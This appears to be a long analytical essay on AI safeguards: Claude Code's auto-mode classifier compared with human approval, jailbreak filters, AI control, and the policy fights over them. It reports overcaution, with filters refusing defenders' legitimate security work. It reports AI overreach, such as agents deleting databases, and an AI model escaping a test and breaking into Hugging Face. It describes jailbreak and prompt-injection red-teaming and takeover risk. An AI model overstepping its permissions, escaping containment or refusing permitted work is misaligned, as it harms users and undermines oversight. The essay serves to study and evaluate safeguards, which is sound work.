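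In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real ones, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues describe their system as a compromise and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

### The experiment with planted commands

The classifier's error rates don't show whether it is better than the people it replaces. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

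Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

By these numbers, the testers would have added little to the check. If a refusal by either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

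Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this decline, but it may not be the only cause. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the later group may have included a larger share of careless testers.

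The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no files of their own to lose and didn't know the project well enough to notice that a command was out of place. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

The experiment may also have been easier for the classifier than real work. A planted command is unrelated to the user's request, and the classifier is designed to compare the two. Real overreach often looks like a reasonable next step, which may be why the classifier caught only 83% of the 52 real cases.

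Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user answers prompts, and the experiment supports this well for people who behave like these testers. It can't show how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer, because the researchers did not select or train anyone to review carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from real work in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an action the user had not explicitly requested caused harm at least as serious as deleting records from a live database.

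This comparison involves real projects, but the percentages refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions than manual mode, 72 against 63, despite its much lower percentage. The result would reverse whenever the flagging rate was more than 2.6 times as high in auto mode. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions of each kind its systems examined and flagged.

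Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised people to review high-stakes work themselves, and those who followed this advice would have had more chances to damage a live database in manual mode. But auto mode suits long tasks, in which an agent takes more actions and so has more chances to do harm. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the published figures are not enough to correct for them.

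The flagged sessions are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, where people and the classifier judged the same commands. They are still some evidence that a check that did well on planted commands would not fail badly in real use.

Customers' figures are harder to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if each consisted of 26 harmless actions. Gusto would have to check how many of the blocks were correct, as a hospital has to do with overridden drug warnings.

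### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had no access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

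Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with approval prompts bypassed, so nearly all of this protection came from the models rather than the check. The results for OpenAI's model show more clearly what a check can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with automated review. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these figures.

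Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, agreed on his blog that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He preferred to limit what an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does less harm.

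### How good a human reviewer would have to be

To do better than auto mode, a person would have to catch more than 83% of dangerous actions like the 52 real cases, and more than 89% of those like the planted commands. The testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many as they did.

The required catch rate also limits how many prompts a person can skim. Suppose a reviewer recognises 95% of dangerous actions when reading properly and none when skimming. The reviewer would have to read 87% of the dangerous prompts properly to catch 83% of the dangerous actions (0.83 ÷ 0.95), and 94% to catch 89%. A reviewer who can tell dangerous prompts from routine ones at a glance could still skim most of the routine ones.

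A company can't assume that programmers who review code carefully also take care when approving a coding agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the finished code would not reveal some actions, such as reading a password file. The developers reported their own behavior, so the true share may well be higher.

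A company also has to consider the people who don't review at all. About a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed. If reviewers in all the other sessions caught 95% of dangerous actions, and the danger were the same in every session, the company would stop 71% of them (0.95 × 0.75). An automatic check that catches 83% would stop more than that if people used it in at least 86% of sessions. A check that people rarely switch off can therefore protect a company better than excellent review in only some sessions, although it would protect the excellent reviewers less well than their own reviewing does.

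### When users write their own rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day in which it took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

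One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which an AI model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

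| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

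The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants as prompts, and the participants approved 133.

These participants approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action and 46% in the group with automated review. Part of the difference could be because people who strongly objected to something could rule it out in advance, which left more permissive participants to answer the prompts. But even if the 31 automatically blocked actions had also led to prompts, and participants had refused all of them, the approval rate would have been 58%. Perhaps people who had already written a cautious rule felt less need to be cautious about each action, but Yan's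 experiment can't establish the reason.

"Never" rules would have worked well for private information, since every action involving it in the simulated day was overreach. But only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable because it kept the decision open when they didn't know what the assistant would do later. Participants in all three groups felt in control, including those with their own rules, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

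### What Yan's automated review did

In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action blocked slightly more overreach than those with automated review. This need not contradict Anthropic's study, because the AI model in Yan's study could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, so people made every decision to block in the automated-review group too.

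The model separated the two kinds of action fairly well, referring all seven cases of overreach and only three of the 11 necessary actions. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have left the user without a ride to the airport. Because the model asked for approval instead, people let 46% of the overreach through.

Auto mode is different because its classifier blocks dangerous actions automatically and involves the user only after repeated blocks. Yan's results show how much protection an accurate detector can lose when it leaves the decision to a person who approves nearly half the time, but they can't show how well an automatic check works.

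### Why people did better in Yan's study

People who had to approve each action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused planted commands. One likely reason is that overreach was more common in Yan's study, where it made up seven of the 18 actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

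In experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, they miss about 10% of targets when these are common but 30–40% or more when they are rare, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The main cause is that people start to demand more evidence before they report a target, not that they become worse at telling targets from other objects. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands may likewise need a stronger reason to refuse the next.

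People missed 40% of the overreach in Yan's study and 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is larger than image-search experiments usually find, and searching an image is different from judging a command.

The prompts in Yan's study were also easier to understand because they described actions in everyday language, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to judge a computer command. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, so they had little time to become tired or careless. They had also just answered questions about very similar cases, including whether an assistant should buy an optional pass or read private messages without being asked. Those questions may have alerted them to what they were about to see.

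People may not have minded some of the overreach they approved. Among participants who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because the task had not included it. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of overreach. Few people would be as relaxed about a command that could destroy a company's data, so the two studies measured somewhat different kinds of mistake.

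Seeing unsafe requests often does little to help people catch them if the approval prompt doesn't show the danger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In many of the unsafe requests, the final action looked harmless and only the earlier steps made it dangerous. For instance, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share.

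Volunteers shown a conventional prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests. A second group, which saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, caught 67.5%. A third group, which saw the same facts arranged around a summary of what the action would do, caught 75.8%. Better information clearly helped, but the study was too small to establish that the summary worked better than the log.

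| Study and type of review | How common danger was | Caught by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompts | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, plain-language prompt for every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 6 of 12 requests | 75.8% |

None of these groups reached 83%, although the studies used different tasks and their percentages aren't directly comparable with the classifier's. Volunteers with the summary, who did best, needed a median of 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as with a conventional prompt. At that speed, 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes. They also refused 14% of safe requests, while auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

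Better prompts may also need automated checks, because software has to trace an agent's earlier steps before it can summarise their consequences. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of violations. If a summary leaves out a violation, even an attentive reviewer may approve it.

### The change of default

Anthropic first offered auto mode only as an optional preview for Team plan customers, and described it as a "middle path" between frequent prompts and no prompts. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Large organisations and customers of cloud providers still had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to examine it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

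By late November, newer versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in VS Code. But manual mode is the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, and for automated runs with nobody present. In these automated runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

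The new default makes compliance much easier. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on its individual and Team plans for the extra computing that the classifier uses. Anthropic says customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but auto mode may not have caused the increase. These customers chose to adopt it, and people who run agents on large tasks may complete more changes in any mode.

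The change mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode. Users who had set Claude Code to bypass prompts keep that setting, although they may see a one-time offer to switch. They have the most to gain from auto mode because they previously had almost no check. People who had answered prompts carefully now get the classifier unless they change the setting back. The overall effect therefore depends on how many of the users who bypassed prompts accept the offer, and Anthropic has not published that figure.

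### Advice for high-stakes work

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. Its documentation also warns against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations. In Vorwerck's article, an engineer at Gusto similarly switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand, except for file edits. Another engineer, at the self-driving company Nuro, also switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, so that he can read each comment before it is sent.

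This advice makes sense only if people review high-stakes actions much more carefully than the testers in the experiment, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. That is plausible for an engineer who knows the system, expects danger and has only a few actions to check, but much less so for someone who uses manual mode all day and faces a hundred mostly routine prompts.

Users can leave auto mode on and write an "ask" rule for particular actions, such as releasing software to customers. Claude Code then asks for approval every time one of these actions comes up, and the user sees few enough prompts to spend half a minute on each. But as Yan's participants show, an "ask" rule protects only if the user is willing to refuse. For an action that an agent should never take, a rule that forbids it is safer because it doesn't depend on the user's attention or the classifier's judgement.

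A team can also use both kinds of review at different points. By default, the classifier blocks an agent from merging a code change into a shared project if no human has approved it. The agent can work for hours without interruption, and a colleague then reviews the finished change before it affects anyone else. However, if the agent deletes a database while working, that review comes too late to recover it.

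## How AI developers decide which safeguards to adopt

When Anthropic designed auto mode, it accepted a few more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer false alarms. AI developers face a similar tradeoff when they filter dangerous requests, protect their models from theft and limit what customers may do with them. These safeguards take computing power and staff time, and customers may switch to a competitor that doesn't use them.

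### A limited budget for safety

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a simple model of how developers choose safeguards. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of its AI's usefulness for safety. The loss can be measured in speed. For example, a safeguard might reduce usefulness by as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20% would. For any given loss, some combination of safeguards provides the most safety, and these best combinations form a frontier.

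People who want more safety can invent safeguards that protect more or reduce usefulness less, which improves the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. They can also persuade the developer to give up more usefulness for safety, which Shlegeris calls increasing its safety budget.

Suppose a company will accept a 5% slowdown and can choose among the safeguards below. Each prevents a fixed share of the harm that the others don't prevent.

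| Safeguard | Slowdown | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of AI agents | 1% | 20% |
| A second person's approval for risky changes | 4% | 30% |
| Isolated computers for sensitive work | 10% | 45% |
| A yearly public safety report | 4% | 5% |

The company does best with monitoring and approval, which together prevent 44% of the harm (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). If engineers could isolate the computers with a slowdown of only 4%, the company could replace approval with isolation and prevent 56%. If it instead accepted a total slowdown of 15%, it could use all three measures at their original slowdowns and prevent 69%.

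### Developers who share the concern and developers under pressure

The model fits best when the developer worries about the same dangers as the people advising it but is in a hurry. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and believe that being overtaken would be disastrous. Such a "rushed reasonable developer" will pick the safeguards that reduce risk the most for the time they take. It may spend more on safety as its AI improves, because a company with a comfortable lead gains less from speeding up. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances soon spread to competitors.

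Other developers care much less about these dangers and act only because someone has influence over them. The model can still apply to them. If valuable employees threaten to quit, the company may agree to changes up to a certain total cost and let those employees choose which ones. The employees will choose the most effective safeguards within that limit, and because they work there, they can check that the company keeps its word.

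This no longer holds when the pressure comes from people who have different beliefs about what is dangerous, or who can't see what the company does. The company then gains the most for the usefulness it gives up by satisfying them. If journalists and politicians ask only for the public report in the table, the company may give up 4% of usefulness for that and 1% for monitoring. The total loss is the same as before, but these measures prevent only 24% of the harm. Finding a way to isolate computers with less loss of usefulness would then change nothing, because nobody outside is asking for isolation.

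Shlegeris gives examples of such pressure. Employees may criticise the company based on opinions they have not thought through. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose safeguards in advance, partly based on what an inspector can verify, and companies lobby to change the selection.

A law that capped a company's total risk would avoid these problems, since the company would look for the cheapest way to actually reduce risk. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a law to work. He thinks companies will run perhaps a 10% or 20% risk per year of an AI takeover. He argues that no regulator would knowingly permit this, so any company that reported an acceptable risk would almost certainly have measured it wrongly. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has less reason to reject a cap.

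A visible safeguard can still be useful, because outsiders have good reason to distrust protection they can't check. Shlegeris himself favours work on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the AI tries to get around them. One of his reasons is that outsiders can test these safeguards more reliably than an AI's motives.

### The danger of asking for too little

Researchers who design safeguards around what companies will accept may lead everyone to ask less of those companies. If several bodies publish safety standards, companies will tend to prefer the least demanding. A company that has adopted a weak standard can then point to it when someone proposes a stronger one.

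A modest standard can prevent more harm on average than a demanding one because it is more likely to be adopted, but it prevents less once adopted. For example, if a demanding standard would prevent 80% of harm but has a 20% chance of adoption, it prevents 16% on average. A modest standard that would prevent 30% and has a 70% chance of adoption prevents 21% on average. This is the same calculation as for protection in use, except that it multiplies by the chance of adoption instead of the share of exposure covered.

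But campaigners can ask for the demanding standard first and fall back on the modest one if the company refuses. If the refusal doesn't change the modest standard's chances, this prevents 33% on average (16% + 0.8 × 21%). Companies might instead stop listening to people they consider unrealistic. With these numbers, asking for the demanding standard first is still better unless a refusal cuts the modest standard's chances from 70% to below about 21%.

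Shlegeris partly shares the worry. He thinks it was healthy to practise taking a company's perspective, because company staff often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. But he fears that the habit has made him think too much about what people with weak influence can do. He still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees will prevent much of the harm with techniques that require little from the company, but he now puts more weight on pushing companies to give up more.

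Anthropic has published enough about its decisions for a rough test of the model. Since the company chooses what to publish and how to explain it, its stated reasons are weaker evidence than what it measured and did.

### Making request filters cheaper

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about making chemical weapons, but people find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a field. To block dangerous requests and answers, a developer can also add classifiers like the one in auto mode.

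Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that another model wrote from a list of rules about what to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. In a test of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might not be practical to deploy.

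The company then built a version that needed less computing. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, its classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing use by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a week-long public demonstration, participants had a ready-made grader that showed how well their attacks were working, and one found a universal jailbreak. This version may have been weaker than the earlier one, but it also faced far more people, so the two tests don't show whether it was.

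Its successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, checks the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. This improved protection, but it used about 50% more computing power than the earlier classifiers. The researchers brought the cost down in two steps:

1. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. The small one cost about a third as much to run, so the pair cost roughly 43% as much as using the large one throughout (0.33 + 0.10).
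2. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the signals the main model already produces as it writes. This screening costs almost nothing.

As in auto mode, an alarm at the first stage leads only to further review. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports figures for the finished system and the results of deliberate attacks.

| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
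|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals added on harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | 18.7 | 5 |

In a million harmless conversations, the new rate would mean about 500 wrongful refusals, compared with 3,800 at the old rate. The old rate is uncertain because it came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which 0.38% is only 19, and the rise was not statistically significant. For the new system, the researchers ran the classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic and counted how often they raised an alarm. This measurement is much better, and if anything it overstates wrongful refusals, because some of the alarms may have been correct.

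The improvement in protection is less certain than the savings. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate they would have found about four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, the new classifiers are almost certainly not much worse than the old ones, and they are far cheaper.

This fits the model well. Cunningham and colleagues write that the costs and refusals of the 2025 system "limited the deployment viability". Engineers removed most of both without requiring Anthropic to care more about safety. This doesn't show that the company would otherwise have had no filters, since it had long run narrow ones against biological weapons.

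### Blocking too much in order to release sooner

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much broader filters. It released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters removed, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic said Fable could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or dangerous biological research, and described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal".

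When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable model answers it and the user is notified. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user usually still gets an answer. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier classifiers, because a session can contain many requests, but Fable's filters clearly interrupt people more.

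Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many of the false alarms were deliberate. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could then ask about their lab results, but Fable 5 still did not answer professional questions about virology or drug design.

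Anthropic acted as a reasonable developer in a hurry would. It had a crude safeguard ready and a precise one still unfinished, and it judged that frustrating biologists for a few months was less harmful than delaying the release for everyone. A company that cared only about sales would also have wanted an early release, but would have had less reason to turn away so many biology users. The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some usefulness, but not how long a delay it would have accepted if the crude safeguard had not been available.

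### One model with two sets of safeguards

By November Anthropic had made this split a regular arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Separate tiers help because a classifier often can't distinguish attackers from defenders. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Activities like penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, fall in between. An attacker would ask for the same help, so the difference is who is asking and whether they are authorized.

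Suppose one in 100 members of the public who ask for a working attack program means harm, but only one in 10,000 people at organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Blocking the request would turn away 99 honest people for every attacker among the public, and 9,999 for every attacker at the vetted organisations. The same filter can therefore be sensible for Fable, which the public can use, but too restrictive for Mythos, which is limited to vetted organisations. The case for leaving the filter off Mythos depends on the vetting, and it weakens if attackers can steal a vetted organisation's account.

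Anthropic also made Fable's filters less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two fields, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. It would have to publish how many dangerous requests each version missed to show that it made the filters more accurate and did not simply loosen them.

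### The defenders' complaints

Security professionals had complained about Fable from the start. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable refused any task even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so blocking it is a false alarm. The company acknowledged that many users found the safeguards overly broad.

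Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, calls the work lost to such refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers do not face. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual AI model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions.

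Talos does not name the model that refused, so the incident is not evidence about Fable specifically. It also does not give a refusal rate, though it sensibly advises security teams to measure their own. It suggests that they run a gateway that automatically sends every refused request to an unrestricted model. This would in effect bypass the filter, which is reasonable for a team investigating a break-in. But a filter that pushes defenders to an unrestricted model also no longer limits anything else they do with that model.

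Whether the filters are worth these losses depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Talos argues that open models have nearly caught up, in which case blocking Fable would hinder attackers only slightly. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. It therefore tries to make Fable find only flaws that other widely available models could also find, and refuse to find the rest. Anthropic will have to loosen the filters as open models improve, or they will burden defenders without slowing attackers.

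### A filter added under government pressure

Three days after Fable's release, the US government imposed export controls on both new models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Public access to Fable did not resume until 1 July.

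Anthropic found in tests that older and weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic believed the reported method had reached only the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, and said this would cause more false alarms in routine coding.

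If Anthropic's account is right, it accepted a greater compliance burden to block something attackers could already do with other tools. Under the trade-off model, a developer free to choose its own safeguards would not be expected to do that. The decision is easier to explain as an effort to satisfy a government that had just shut the product down, the kind of outside pressure Shlegeris describes. However, Anthropic had an interest in calling the weakness minor, and officials may have worried that the same method would reveal worse flaws later.

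Anthropic and several partners then drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they could use it and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. If officials adopted such a scale, their demands would depend more on how dangerous a jailbreak was and less on how alarming a report looked.

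### Which insiders a security standard must stop

Developers also have to decide which thieves to guard against. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run the model without any filters. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. Its ASL-3 level applies, among other cases, to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

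In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard. The standard still required protection against criminal hackers and ordinary employees, but no longer against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. It already excluded attackers working for a state that specifically targeted Anthropic.

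Anthropic described the change as minor. It argued that theft of the weights contributed little to the danger ASL-3 was meant to address, which was amateurs getting help with weapons. Protection against these insiders would also hinder daily work, because researchers need to use the weights to improve the model.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a company should not lower a requirement just before having to meet it. He also doubted that the change was small. Anthropic had not said how many employees the exception covered, and an exception for 20 people is very different from one for most of the technical staff. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own insiders may not be able to stop organised criminals either. Thieves might also steal a model for commercial reasons and then let it spread to people who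 would use it for weapons.

Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the trade-off model, under which a developer with limited resources should drop a burdensome protection that prevents little of the harm in question. But the timing is also consistent with Anthropic moving the limit because it was about to cross it, much as NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. Anthropic could have made its explanation more convincing by publishing the number of people affected and proposing the change well before a release depended on it.

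### When a customer refuses the safeguard

A developer can also use its contracts to limit what customers may do. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It later asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed.

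On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials normally reserve the supply-chain risk label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

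Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the Department had relied on two different laws:

| Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, August | Title 10 of the US Code, section 3252 | For Anthropic: the designation was invalid under the law and punished the company for speaking out |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | For the Department, by two votes to one |

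The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the supply-chain act did not require proof of bad motives, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Under the majority's reading, the Department needed to show only that its concern was reasonable.

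### The Department's case and Anthropic's

The Department's strongest argument is that soldiers could die if an AI system refused to work during an operation. It cited one case in which Claude declined to answer researchers at a government agency and another in which Anthropic said a possible operation would break its terms. Strategic Air Command similarly feared that launch codes under someone else's control would fail when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave this uncertainty too little weight. He says a company is free to decline the government's business, but the military must be able to demand more from a supplier it depends on.

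The evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The two sides also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two uses Anthropic says it refused. The same article, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks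 had failed, so the limits evidently allowed a good deal of military work.

Few people would dispute that the Pentagon could have switched suppliers if it disliked the terms. The designation went further by restricting what the Pentagon's contractors could use. By April, after early court rulings, contractors could use Claude for other customers but not in their work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring such a penalty. They also called the justification a pretext because Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he formally made it, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

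In the trade-off model, outsiders push a developer to adopt safeguards, and the developer resists because of the cost. In this case, a customer punished the developer for keeping them. Anthropic gave up military business to keep its two limits, which suggests it will give up more for safety than commercial interest alone would explain. But if the Pentagon can buy a comparable model without the limits, it can still do what they prohibit, just without Claude. The limits would prevent more harm if other suppliers insisted on the same terms, but the designation gives those suppliers a reason not to.

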